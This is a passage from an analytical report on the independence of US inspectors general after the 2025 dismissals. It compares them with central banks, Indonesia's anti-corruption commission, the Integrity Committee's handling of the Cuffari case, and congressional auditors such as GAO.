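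The IG system as a whole kept working. IG offices issued 1,999 audit, inspection and evaluation reports in fiscal 2025, and their investigations led to 3,957 successful prosecutions, according to CIGIE's *2025 Annual Report to the President*. Much of that work must have begun before January 2025, however, because a large audit or a criminal case can take years.

### Did the dismissals cause the fall?

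The Partnership says the dismissals, political replacements and staff cuts "may be driving" the decline. It is right to be cautious, because its figures cannot separate one cause from another.

The 43-day government shutdown of October and November 2025 probably caused some of the fall in output, since it took up nearly a quarter of the six months in question. The Partnership cites the shutdown as a reason semiannual reports came out late, but does not adjust the output figures for it. An office that lost six weeks of work could easily have issued 15% fewer audits in that period and caught up later. But the shutdown cannot explain falls of 55% or more, since every department faced it and most did far better.

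Those extreme cases also pull the averages down. The averages appear to give each department equal weight. If they do, Treasury, Education and HUD account for about 15 of the 25 percentage points by which investigative reports fell, and the other eight departments with figures had an average fall of about 13%. Two departments issued more audit reports than before. So severe damage in a few offices, with modest or no decline in many others, fits the data at least as well as a general collapse does.

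Staff cuts are the most obvious direct cause. Audit output fell by less than staffing did, which suggests that the remaining auditors were about as productive as before. Investigations fell by more, which the Partnership attributes to short-staffed offices dropping discretionary work first. But an office may also open fewer investigations because its new head doesn't want them or because its investigators are afraid, and a count of reports can't be used to distinguish these causes.

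Some offices lost staff even though they kept their IGs. According to Pasternak's figures, the offices at Justice and Homeland Security, whose IGs survived the January dismissals, shrank by 13% and 12% between 2024 and 2026. The offices at Agriculture and Health and Human Services, whose IGs Trump dismissed, shrank by the same percentages. Treasury had no confirmed IG to dismiss, and its office lost the largest share of staff of all. This suggests that the staff losses were a separate pressure and not simply a result of the dismissals. The comparison is imperfect because everyone in these offices knew what had happened to the other IGs, and Homeland Security's IG has accused that department of systematically obstructing the office's work.

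The counts have other weaknesses. A report on one clinic counts the same as a report on a national programme, and the Partnership had to revise its figures for Veterans Affairs after receiving advice on which reports to count. The 2020 to 2024 baseline may also be unusually high, because IGs had a great deal of pandemic relief fraud to investigate. León and Piper see little reason to think the offices are now writing fewer but more ambitious reports. They are probably right, but they offer no measure of the reports' quality.

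By their count, semiannual reports for the second half of fiscal 2025 took an average of 106 days to become public, twice the earlier average of 53 but still within the Act's limit of about 120 days. The clear breach was at Homeland Security, whose report took nine months. The office blamed repeated shutdowns.

### What the new IGs did with the work

The numbers cannot show which reports went missing or what the published ones left out. The most detailed evidence on that comes from *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, an August 2026 investigation by the Washington news outlet NOTUS. It relies heavily on accounts from 11 current and former staff members, most of them anonymous, but it also draws on draft reports, a recording and an interview with Mason.

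The Veterans Affairs case is the best documented because Mason confirmed much of it. Her office used to publish early alerts about urgent problems, such as risks to patients, before finishing a full report. Two people told NOTUS that Mason ended the alerts after the Secretary's office complained that they distracted senior staff. Mason said they were burdensome and had little effect. She also confirmed that her office no longer offers to brief Congress a week before an important report comes out, and now briefs committees only on the day of publication and only if they ask.

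Drafts show that before at least one report was released, Mason removed whole sections on how the loss of primary care doctors was affecting the department's health system. She told her staff that the subject was outside the report's scope, and told NOTUS that medical staff's concerns about shortages were "hearsay". Although an IG has every right to edit a report, and some drafts do include irrelevant material, this edit is hard to defend because Mason also said her office was waiting for the department to clarify its workforce goals before raising concerns about staffing cuts. Waiting gives the department control over when her office criticizes it.

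At Labor, D'Esposito dismissed the career official who ran investigations almost immediately after taking office, according to two people who spoke to NOTUS. The official had been leading an inquiry into alleged misconduct by the Labor Secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, who had served in the House with D'Esposito. Chavez-DeRemer has since resigned, and as of August his office had not released a report. D'Esposito's office did not respond to NOTUS, so his reasons are unknown. At HUD, the acting IG, Brian Harrison, told staff that Congress intended an IG to be "the strong right arm of the secretary".

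In a smaller case at the Defense Department, an advocacy group asked the new IG, Platte Moring, to look into Army helicopter flights near the home of the musician Kid Rock and at a protest against Trump. Moring's office replied by letter that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the authority to end any administrative review and had decided not to pursue the matter, so the IG "will not investigate" that decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Watchdog Declines to Probe Kid Rock Flights* (2026). The IG would have had to tell Congress if Hegseth had used his statutory power to stop an investigation, but that duty did not arise because the IG declined to start one.

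That office has continued to examine some sensitive subjects. In May 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026), as it now calls itself, published an evaluation of how well the military was carrying out its plan to reduce harm to civilians. It also announced a review of how US Southern Command chooses targets.

Some IGs turned their attention away from their agencies altogether. Broadwater (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* that new appointees had directed investigations towards alleged fraud in the states. Two of them had also publicly criticised Democratic opponents of Trump, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and Attorney General Letitia James of New York. Fraud in federal programmes that states run is a proper subject for an IG. But an office that is losing staff has to take investigators off other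 work to pursue it, and the agency's leaders benefit if that other work was investigating the agency.

### The administration's defence

The administration has defended the dismissals on political and constitutional grounds. In January 2025 the White House called the dismissed IGs "rogue, partisan bureaucrats who have weaponized the justice system" (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*). A White House budget office spokesman later told CBS News that IGs had become "corrupt, partisan" and in some cases had lied to the public.

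The evidence about party ties gives little support to the charge. The Washington Examiner's *Democratic donors among inspectors general dismissed by Trump* found donors to both parties in the group. Mark Greenblatt, the Interior Department's IG, had worked for Senate Republicans, donated to Republican politicians and been appointed by Trump. John Sopko, who oversaw spending on Afghanistan, had embarrassed the Biden administration in 2024 by reporting that US aid had reached the Taliban. Individual IGs may still have been biased or bad at the job. To say so under the law, Trump needed only to write to Congress and name their faults, but he did not do this in any of these 17 cases.

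The constitutional argument is stronger. Government lawyers told Reyes that Congress may not limit the President's power to dismiss executive officials. Eric Soskin, the dismissed Transportation IG, sided with the government against his former colleagues. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), he argued that the Constitution makes at-will removal the "overwhelming default rule" and that none of the narrow exceptions covered IGs.

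Mason defended her role to NOTUS, saying that she works "for the president of the United States", that the job is not about "gotcha", and that she alone makes the final decisions, even when she relays the Secretary's concerns. A White House spokeswoman called Trump's nominees highly qualified and said he was restoring integrity to government. An IG who gets on with the agency's leaders may achieve more, as the Senate committee behind the 1978 Act believed. But the administration says its priority is fighting fraud, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the government was undermining that effort by weakening the IGs.

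### What the notice rule achieved

The rule gave the dismissed IGs a legal claim against Trump's emails, which would otherwise have been lawful. Reyes publicly found that the President had broken the law, and the IGs may yet get back pay. Senators of both parties could also point to a specific legal duty, so their complaint was more than a disagreement about personnel.

The rule did not delay the dismissals or produce any reasons for them. The Act does not say what happens when a president ignores it, so enforcement depended on a lawsuit. The court took eight months to rule, and the right at stake was only to 30 more days in office. In October 2025, a month after Reyes called the violation obvious in that ruling, Trump dismissed Parisa Salehi, the IG of the Export-Import Bank. According to Pasternak, he again gave Congress neither proper notice nor a reason.

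Congress could have penalized the dismissals by refusing to confirm replacements or by holding up other business, but it did not. A staff member in one of the IGs' offices told Senate investigators that the dismissals and "the lack of congressional response" had shown that the Act "doesn't protect us at all", so people now had to do their work "based on who's in power".

The limits on acting replacements held up better. After Trump dismissed the Education Department's IG, Rocque, who already worked in the office, took over as an acting official without Senate confirmation and told Congress that the department was stonewalling the office's inquiry. When Trump replaced her, he sent Congress a message naming her successor. The law required him to choose someone who already worked in an IG's office, which kept the department from putting one of its own managers in charge of the inquiry. Rocque's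 office had about four months to pursue it.

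## Do legal protections make watchdogs more effective, or only harder to remove?

Legal protections seem to help most where politicians would face consequences for ignoring them, and to do little elsewhere. The best evidence comes from central banks, while studies of regulators and audit offices are fewer and partly contradict each other. Any protection also needs a way to deal with officials who abuse it. The American system for investigating inspectors general has been too slow to do this well, and presidents have not always acted on its findings.

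### Central banks

Central banks are not watchdogs, but their governors face similar pressure. A government approaching an election may want low interest rates, and a governor who refuses may lose their job. Economists have studied central banks closely because inflation is an outcome they can compare across countries.

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. The score covered the governor's appointment, term and dismissal, the bank's control over monetary policy, its legal objectives, and limits on its lending to the government. They also counted how often each country changed governors, since governments can ignore the law. Among industrial countries, those whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation. Among developing countries,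 the legal score did not predict inflation, but countries that changed governors more often had higher inflation.

Argentina shows how much practice can differ from the law. Its central bank governors had a legal term of four years but lasted about one year on average, and by custom they offered to resign when the government changed.

Turnover is a rough measure of independence, because a governor who always obeys the finance minister may stay for decades. Some of the link between turnover and inflation may also come from governments replacing governors who had failed. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*, studied 137 countries and found that high inflation made a governor more likely to be replaced.

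Later research has weakened the original finding but not overturned it. Klomp and de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies of central bank independence and inflation. They found signs that journals had favoured positive results, but an effect remained after they corrected for this. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that a politically influential financial industry that dislikes inflation will secure both low inflation and an independent central bank, so the law is not the real cause.

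*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and colleagues, 2008) examined how inflation changed after countries reformed their central banks. Reform helped most in countries with moderate limits on their rulers' power. Rulers under weak limits could ignore the new law, while countries with strong limits already had fairly good policy. If watchdogs follow the same pattern, the value of a removal law depends on the consequences a leader faces for breaking it. Donald Trump faced very few when he broke the notice rule for inspectors general in January 2025.

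### Regulators and audit offices

Researchers have no equivalent of the inflation rate for judging regulators, so they often study appointments instead. Hanretty and Koop, whose data on Western European regulators came up earlier, found that agencies with more formal independence also had more actual independence. The strength of a country's rule of law also mattered.

*Credibility Versus Control* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2015) is less encouraging. It covers about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries, and finds that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the top jobs at agencies with more formal independence. Ministers who cannot give a regulator orders have more reason to choose someone who will do what they want without being told. The two studies are hard to reconcile, and both infer how officials behave from how they were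 appointed. Still, they suggest that removal protection without an outside check on appointments may protect a party loyalist.

In *Does Organizational Design of Supreme Audit Institutions Matter?*, Blume and Voigt (2011) studied national audit offices in up to 40 countries and found that independence had no clear effect on fiscal policy, government effectiveness or productivity. They found no clear effect of an office's mandate or structure either, except that people perceived more corruption in countries where the audit office worked like a court. A sample of 40 countries is too small to rule out a modest benefit from independence, and a country's productivity depends on many things besides its auditors.

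All these comparisons are distorted because countries that respect watchdogs also tend to write laws protecting them, which makes the laws look more effective than they are. A distrusted government may also pass a strict law to reassure investors or foreign donors, which makes the laws look less effective. Statistical controls can remove only part of either distortion.

US inspectors general (IGs) offer little basis for comparison because nearly all of them work under similar removal rules. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a recent fall in their output, but the fall has too many possible causes to show whether the law makes IGs more effective. In 2007, GAO said that the success or failure of an IG's office is "largely determined by the individual IG" (quoted in CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725*, 2026).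 If GAO is right, a removal rule can keep a good IG in office but won't make a weak one effective.

### Indonesia's anti-corruption commission

Comparing one country before and after a change of law avoids some of these problems, since the country's history and courts stay the same. Indonesia allows this comparison. A 2002 law set up the Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK), with its own investigators and prosecutors and the power to tap telephones without a court order. Five commissioners led it for fixed four-year terms. It became famous for sting operations that caught ministers, legislators and judges taking bribes, and it won nearly all its cases.

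In September 2019 parliament amended the law within about two weeks, and large student protests followed. The commissioners kept their fixed terms, but the amendments changed almost everything around them:

- The KPK became part of the executive branch.
- Its staff had to become civil servants.
- A new supervisory board had to approve wiretaps, searches and seizures.
- The commission gained the power to drop cases that it had not finished within two years.

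The staffing change did lasting damage. In 2021 employees had to take a civics test to become civil servants, and 75 of about 1,350 failed, including some of the KPK's best-known investigators. The commission dismissed 57 people that September, although Indonesia's ombudsman had found maladministration in how officials ran the test. The Constitutional Court had already struck down the supervisory board's power to approve wiretaps and searches in May 2021, but this did not bring the investigators back.

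Indonesia's anti-corruption commission, the KPK, carried out 30 sting operations in 2018 and 21 in 2019, then 7 in 2020 and 6 in 2021. The pandemic probably explains part of the drop in 2020, but the number recovered only to 10 in 2022, well after the worst disruption. Indonesia's score on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, where 100 is the cleanest, also fell from 40 in 2019 to 34 in 2022, though the index measures opinions rather than actual bribery.

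The KPK also got new leaders at almost the same time as the new law, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Parliament chose Firli Bahuri, a police general, to lead the commission from December 2019. In November 2023 the Jakarta police named him as a suspect in the extortion of a former agriculture minister whom the KPK was investigating. He denied it, and left office the next month. The case is still good evidence that fixed terms for an institution's leaders do not protect its work when politicians can choose those leaders and change the status of everyone below them.

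### An inspector general found to have abused his office

Joseph Cuffari has been the Homeland Security Department's inspector general since 2019. On 2 October 2024, after a years-long inquiry, the Integrity Committee of CIGIE, the council of inspectors general, sent President Joe Biden a report on Cuffari and recommended "appropriate action, up to and including removal".

The committee found that Cuffari had misled the Senate during his confirmation by not disclosing that he was under investigation for ethics violations when he retired from the Justice Department in 2013, according to Nextgov's *DHS IG committed ‘substantial misconduct,’ governmental watchdog finds* (2024). He had also spent about $1.4 million on a law firm to investigate three former senior members of his staff. POGO's *DHS Watchdog Repeatedly Misled Congress, Federal Probe Finds* quotes the committee as finding "clear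 circumstantial evidence" that he did this in reprisal for whistleblowing. He told Congress that he was a "mere witness" in the law firm's inquiry, but he had tried to pressure someone into giving an interview.

One of the three was his former deputy, Jennifer Costello, whom he had fired. Government Executive's *DHS inspector general pays $1.2M settlement to former deputy* (2023) reports that his office later paid her $1.17 million and agreed to record her departure as a resignation.

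Cuffari denied wrongdoing, and some evidence supported him. After 70 interviews, the law firm concluded that the main subject of its inquiry had "planted and then cultivated seeds of divisiveness", with help from the other two, according to Government Executive (2021). The Integrity Committee cleared the other two but agreed that Costello had wrongfully resisted Cuffari's leadership, including by insulting him in front of staff. So he did inherit a badly divided office, but that does not explain his answers to the Senate. The committee also said its staff had offered to find a disinterested federal watchdog to investigate instead of the law firm.

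He also spent years trying to discredit the inquiry, according to POGO's *A Watchdog’s War on Oversight*, and a federal court dismissed his lawsuit against the committee in 2023. The committee chose not to pursue three further allegations, including that he had delayed reports on sexual harassment in the department. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Raskin and Thompson Call for Removal of Inspector General Cuffari* (2024) explains that the committee doubted he would cooperate and did not want to delay the findings it already had. An IG under investigation could therefore limit the case against him by being uncooperative.

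Government Executive's *Despite critical report, Biden hasn’t taken disciplinary action against DHS watchdog* (2024) found that Biden had done nothing two months after receiving the report. He left office in January 2025 with Cuffari still in his post. Removal protection was not the reason, because Biden had only to give Congress notice and detailed reasons, and the 187-page investigative report contained many. But any president who dismisses an IG appointed by a political rival can expect accusations of partisanship, however strong the case, and no rule required Biden even to reply to the committee.

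Trump then spared Cuffari in the mass dismissals of 2025. Cuffari's record, and the fact that he served at the President's pleasure, may have given him reason to keep quiet, but on 2 March 2026 he told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work. His letter, which Senator Peters attached to one of his own, listed 11 refusals of access to records or intelligence programmes. The department's top lawyer had asked him to justify his requests further and warned of "fishing expeditions". Cuffari's past misconduct gives the department an easy way to discredit him, though it doesn't make his complaint wrong.

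A similar finding against another IG also took years. The Integrity Committee began investigating Laura Wertheimer, the IG of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, in 2017. According to Law & Crime, the committee concluded that she had abused her authority by retaliating against employees who complained about her. The letter with its conclusions went to Biden, who did not take office until 2021. Wertheimer resigned that year.

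### The committee that investigates inspectors general

House Republicans had their own complaint about the Integrity Committee, alleging that it had singled out Cuffari, a Trump appointee, after he criticised the Biden administration's border policies. Lucas (2026) recounts the allegation in *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, and says that the House Oversight Committee asked for a GAO investigation in September 2024.

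GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (June 2026) examined how well the committee followed its own rules between October 2020 and March 2025. In that time the committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations. The report did not rule on whether the committee had treated Cuffari unfairly.

| What the rules require | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| A lawyer checks complaints that the programme manager considers frivolous | The committee's chair had left these decisions to the programme manager alone since January 2021 |
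| Cases meet set deadlines for opening and review | About 24% of cases met all of them |
| An investigation ends within 150 days, or the committee keeps Congress informed | Five investigations took between 427 and 1,246 days, and 10 of 73 updates to Congress were missing |
| The office conducting an investigation reports to the committee monthly | 37 of 90 reports were missing |
| Final reports address all relevant aspects of the investigation | In four of the five, the committee's conclusions differed from the investigators', often with no explanation |

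The 24% figure on delay is an estimate from a random sample of 79 cases, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, and it covers only the early stages of a case. The most common lapse was a late decision by the Justice Department or the Office of Special Counsel, which screen complaints before the committee sees them. GAO chose the five investigations by hand and warned that they might not be typical. The House Oversight Committee went further in *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report*, writing that investigations "routinely exceeded" the deadline. Five cases are too few to establish that, though it is probably true.

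The investigations appear to take so long mainly because the committee has no investigators of its own. It has three full-time staff and a lawyer on loan, and its fiscal 2025 budget was $1.3 million. For each investigation, it has to find an IG's office willing to lend people, and it has no say over whom that office assigns. Its officials told GAO that they struggled to find offices that would prioritize this work. GAO also found no record in the five files that anyone had checked whether the borrowed investigators were independent of the person under investigation.

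Delay can change the outcome of a case. In one of the five, the investigators concluded that an official had not been candid with them, but the committee overruled them because it blamed the official's poor answers on the four years between the events and the investigation. Delay also hurts innocent IGs, who could spend more than three years under suspicion while their agencies dismiss each critical report as the work of someone facing an inquiry.

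### The bill to abolish the council

In July 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, put forward a bill to abolish CIGIE. The bill's supporters relied on the GAO report, according to *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026).

Comer's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would transfer much of the council's work to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The director would write standards for IGs' inspections, plan audits and investigations that span several agencies, run the website that publishes IGs' reports, and mediate disputes that IGs' offices submit over who should handle a case. Training would move to the federal police academies. CREW and other advocacy groups say the bill would also eliminate the Integrity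 Committee.

The House committee approved the bill before the August recess, John Roth writes in POGO's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs* (2026). It was still pending in Congress in late September, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026).

GAO's findings support reforming the Integrity Committee but give little support to this bill. GAO did not recommend abolishing anything, and CIGIE accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations. CIGIE's chair, Veterans Affairs IG Cheryl Mason, told GAO that some mechanism for holding IGs to account was "critical". The bill would also give the President's budget director a say in how IGs examine agencies that the President runs. That director has already used control of funding against CIGIE. OMB withheld all of CIGIE's funds at the start of October 2025,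 although CIGIE had more than $27 million in its account, and kept it closed for 48 days. CIGIE's website went down, along with more than two dozen sites and hotlines it hosted for IGs' offices.

Fifteen former inspectors general and acting inspectors general opposed the bill in a letter that POGO (2026) published. They know the system well, but some have a personal stake in it. Trump removed Steve Linick, Paul Martin and Mark Greenblatt from their posts, and Diana Shaw was one of the three people Cuffari had investigated. The letter accepts that the system could be improved but does not say how.

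In September, *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) covered a panel at which Allison Lerner, a former chair of CIGIE, suggested that Congress give the council a dedicated appropriation. CIGIE now relies mainly on contributions from its members. An appropriation would reduce its dependence on other IGs' shrinking budgets, but would not by itself prevent another shutdown, because agencies may spend only what OMB releases to them. Congress would also have to limit OMB's power to withhold the money.

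The U.S. House of Representatives' *Integrity in Government Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Democrats introduced in June 2025, would instead limit the reasons for removing certain IGs and create an IG for the Executive Office of the President. It would make good IGs safer but would not speed up the investigation of bad ones. Its legality depends on how far the Constitution lets Congress restrict the President.

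### Catching the bad official without exposing the good one

For-cause protection would not have stopped a president from removing Cuffari, because misleading the Senate and spending public money on reprisals would count as cause under almost any definition. Vaguer grounds for removal are harder to get right. The Integrity Committee can investigate "conduct that undermines the independence or integrity reasonably expected" of an IG. That phrase covers Cuffari's conduct, but a president could also apply it to any IG whose reports seemed biased. A safer standard would list abuse of authority, gross waste, retaliation, deceiving the legislature and persistent failure to do required work, and would state that the content of an audit or investigation is never a ground for removal.

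Such a standard would miss timid watchdogs, because an IG who cuts an awkward section from a report or never opens an awkward inquiry is usually acting within the job's legal powers. Making weak work a ground for dismissal would let the people being overseen judge the work, which is what the protections exist to prevent. Non-renewable terms and published reviews by outside auditors are better suited to this problem, though both are slow.

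The outside body matters more than the wording of the standard, because it decides whether the accusation is true. It needs its own investigators, like those the IGs' offices at the Defense and Agriculture Departments already have for cases against senior officials. It also needs members the overseen party did not choose. The Integrity Committee consists of IGs, an FBI representative and an official from the government ethics office. This relied on IGs being largely nonpartisan. If a president replaces enough of them, the committee that judges the rest will eventually change too.

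The body should screen every complaint, since people can harass a watchdog by flooding the body with accusations. Two people should read each one, because a single careless reader could discard a complaint that matters. The body should close weak cases quickly and say so in writing. An accused official should normally keep working, but should have no control over the witnesses' jobs or the records. Witnesses in the Cuffari inquiry asked for confidentiality because they feared reprisals from the leaders of his office.

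Finally, someone has to act on the findings. Congress could require the President to respond publicly to a finding of serious misconduct within, say, 60 days, either by starting a removal or by explaining why the official should stay. This would extend the notice-and-reasons rule to decisions to keep an IG. Under such a requirement, Biden could still have kept Cuffari, but he would have had to explain why publicly.

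A stricter version would allow removal only if the outside body found misconduct and the President agreed to dismiss. This would better protect a good IG, since both would have to fail before one was removed, but a failure by either could let a bad IG stay in office. The stricter rule is therefore worth having only if the outside body can finish its cases in months.

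## What does reporting to the legislature add?

Reporting to the legislature makes a finding harder to suppress, because some of the people who receive it don't work for the person it embarrasses. It does much less to protect the official who sends it, whose protection depends largely on which branch they belong to. Inspectors general (IGs) belong to the executive branch. The head of the GAO works for Congress alone, so a president cannot simply dismiss them. But the US Constitution does not allow an officer whom Congress can remove to carry out the law.

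### The 2019 whistleblower complaint

The complaint that led to Donald Trump's first impeachment was a hard test of dual reporting, because it accused the President himself. US law gives intelligence employees a protected way to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" involving secret information. It resembles the seven-day letter that other IGs use, and in 2019 it had three steps:

1. The employee took the complaint to the IG for the intelligence agencies.
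2. The IG had 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible and, if it did, to send it to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees those agencies.
3. The Director had seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of both houses, with any comments.

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint alleging that Trump had used his office to seek foreign help in the 2020 election. It centred on a call on 25 July, in which Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the IG, found the complaint credible and sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Maguire had until 2 September to pass it on.

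Maguire did not forward the complaint to Congress at first. He consulted the White House and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit whose opinions bind the executive branch. Its lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern", because the law covered intelligence activities under the Director's authority and a president's call to a foreign leader was not one of them. On that reading, Maguire had no duty to forward it. The statute's wording gave the argument some support, but the opinion let the executive branch decide whether Congress could see a complaint about the president. About 70 inspectors general later signed a letter objecting that the opinion would deter whistleblowers.

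On 9 September Atkinson wrote to the two committees that a complaint existed and that Maguire had not forwarded it. He did not describe its contents, because he accepted that he needed Maguire's permission. Adam Schiff, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, issued a subpoena four days later and made the dispute public. Newspapers soon reported that the complaint involved Trump and Ukraine. On 24 September the Senate unanimously called for the complaint's release, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry. The committees received the complaint the next day, 23 days late.

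The formal channel therefore failed at its third step, but the IG was free to write to Congress, and his letter made up for the failure. The letter may also have helped release $391 million in military aid to Ukraine. The White House had been withholding the money and released it two days after Atkinson wrote, although senators of both parties had also been pressing for it.

The House impeached Trump in December 2019 and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. When Trump dismissed Atkinson two months later, he officially cited lost confidence, but he told reporters the next day that Atkinson had done "a terrible job" and had taken a "fake report" to Congress. Presidents rarely state so plainly that an IG lost the job for reporting to the legislature, and Congress did nothing to keep Atkinson in office.

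### Auditors who belong to the legislature

The US and UK national auditors both examine government spending and report what they find to the legislature. They have far more protection from the executive than an IG does.

| | IG for the intelligence agencies | US Comptroller General | UK Comptroller and Auditor General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President, with the Senate's consent | President, with the Senate's consent, after a commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates | The monarch, at the request of the House of Commons |
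| Term | Indefinite | 15 years, not renewable | 10 years, not renewable |
| Removal | President, with reasons to Congress 30 days ahead | Impeachment, or a joint resolution of Congress on listed grounds | The monarch, at the request of both Houses of Parliament |
| Money | Separate account in the intelligence budget | Annual vote of Congress | Annual vote of the Commons, on a figure from a commission of MPs |

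Congress can remove the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, by joint resolution. The grounds include inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance, and Congress must first hold a hearing. The President must sign the resolution, or two-thirds of both houses must override a veto, so neither branch can easily act alone. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General.

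The UK's Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, is an officer of the House of Commons. The Prime Minister needs the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee to propose a candidate. The chair comes from the opposition, so the government's opponents have a veto that no one in the US Congress has. Parliament limited the term to ten years in 2011. John Bourn, an earlier holder of the post, had served for 20 years when he left in 2008 after criticism of his travel expenses.

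The audit office's funding also bypasses ministers. The Public Accounts Commission, a group of nine MPs that includes only one minister, examines the office's budget request and presents it to the Commons. The Commission must consider the Treasury's advice but need not follow it. The auditor's own salary comes from a standing fund that requires no annual vote.

One weakness of the British arrangement is that the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, but removing the auditor would also require the agreement of the House of Lords, where no party normally has a majority. The auditor may not question the merits of government policy, which reduces political conflict but also prevents the auditor from examining some large mistakes.

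### The contest for control of GAO

GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025. Orice Williams Brown, a senior GAO official, has been acting Comptroller General since 30 December. The President had no say in that choice because the law requires the outgoing head to name an acting successor from within the office, as GAO's *Comptroller General* explains. This rule is stronger than the succession rules for any IG's office.

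The pressure on GAO began before Dodaro left. In 2025 GAO refused to take in staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting initiative. House appropriators then proposed cutting its direct funding by 49% and barring it from suing over money that the executive withholds, unless Congress specifically authorized the suit. *Fraud Watchdogs* (Shuppy and Moller, 2025) reports that the Senate's version kept direct funding level. The Senate seems to have prevailed. According to MeriTalk, GAO asked in April 2026 for $860 million, 5.9% more than it had received for the current year, which implies it received about $812 million, the same as in 2025. Because GAO belongs to the legislature, the threat to its budget came from the House of Representatives instead of the White House, and the Senate was able to oppose it.

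GAO's quarrel with the White House is mostly about impoundment, which means withholding money that Congress has told the executive to spend. GAO has repeatedly found that the administration did this illegally. In September 2026 it found that the administration had broken the law by cancelling $810 million without Congress's approval. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan". The administration holds that a legislative agency has no authority over the executive (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*).

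On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Vought's deputy, Eric Ueland, to run GAO for the next 15 years. A 1980 law provides for a commission of ten congressional leaders to recommend at least three candidates when the post falls vacant. Krawzak's *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (2026) reports that the commission agreed on eight names in 1981; in the late 1990s the two parties sent separate lists, and President Clinton chose David Walker, who was on both lists and Clinton's own. This time the commission never met. Republican staff asked some Democratic offices for names on a Wednesday afternoon and set a deadline of 8 a.m. the next day.

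Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, answered that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that the parties had also submitted separate lists the last time. He has a point about the lists, but that time the commission had interviewed about 20 candidates first. The commission is also a weaker safeguard than its critics suggest. When one party controls both houses, as the Republicans did in 2026, it holds six of the ten seats, so the minority can take part in the discussion but has no veto under the law.

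The Senate committee approved Ueland's nomination on 1 December in an 8–7 party-line vote, and the full Senate has yet to vote. In an open letter quoted in *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* (Bracken, 2026), 540 former GAO employees warned that evidence from a leader whom one party sees as partisan "becomes easy to dismiss". Ueland told senators that he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey". John Curtis, a Republican with doubts, has accepted his promise of independence, according to *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (Talking Points Memo, 2026). *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, another Republican with doubts, has kept the nomination out of a group vote, so the Senate must consider it separately.

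Ueland may turn out to be independent, but the law will protect him even if he is a loyalist. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and they could not remove him without Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. One supporter of a Republican appointment, the Foundation for American Innovation, urged senators in *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (January 2026) to fill the post before the election because of its influence over the next 15 years.

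### Why GAO can report but not give orders

Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), an officer whom Congress can remove may investigate and report but may not execute the law. The case concerned a 1985 Act that set falling limits on the federal deficit. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit, the budget offices of the White House and Congress would send estimates to the Comptroller General, who would calculate how much to cut from each programme. The President then had to order exactly those cuts.

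The Supreme Court struck down this part of the Act. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that deciding what the budget law required, and binding the President to that decision, was executive work. Congress could remove the Comptroller General on grounds as broad as "inefficiency", so, he argued, it could punish an officer who displeased it. Letting such an officer execute the law would therefore, in his view, give Congress control over how the law was executed, which the Constitution assigns to the executive.

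Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that the threat of removal was imaginary because Congress had never used the power and a joint resolution would normally need the President's agreement. Justice Harry Blackmun thought that if the unused removal power did conflict with the budget law, the Court should strike down the removal power and keep the budget law. Both justices described how the office worked in practice more realistically than the majority did, but the majority's rule still governs.

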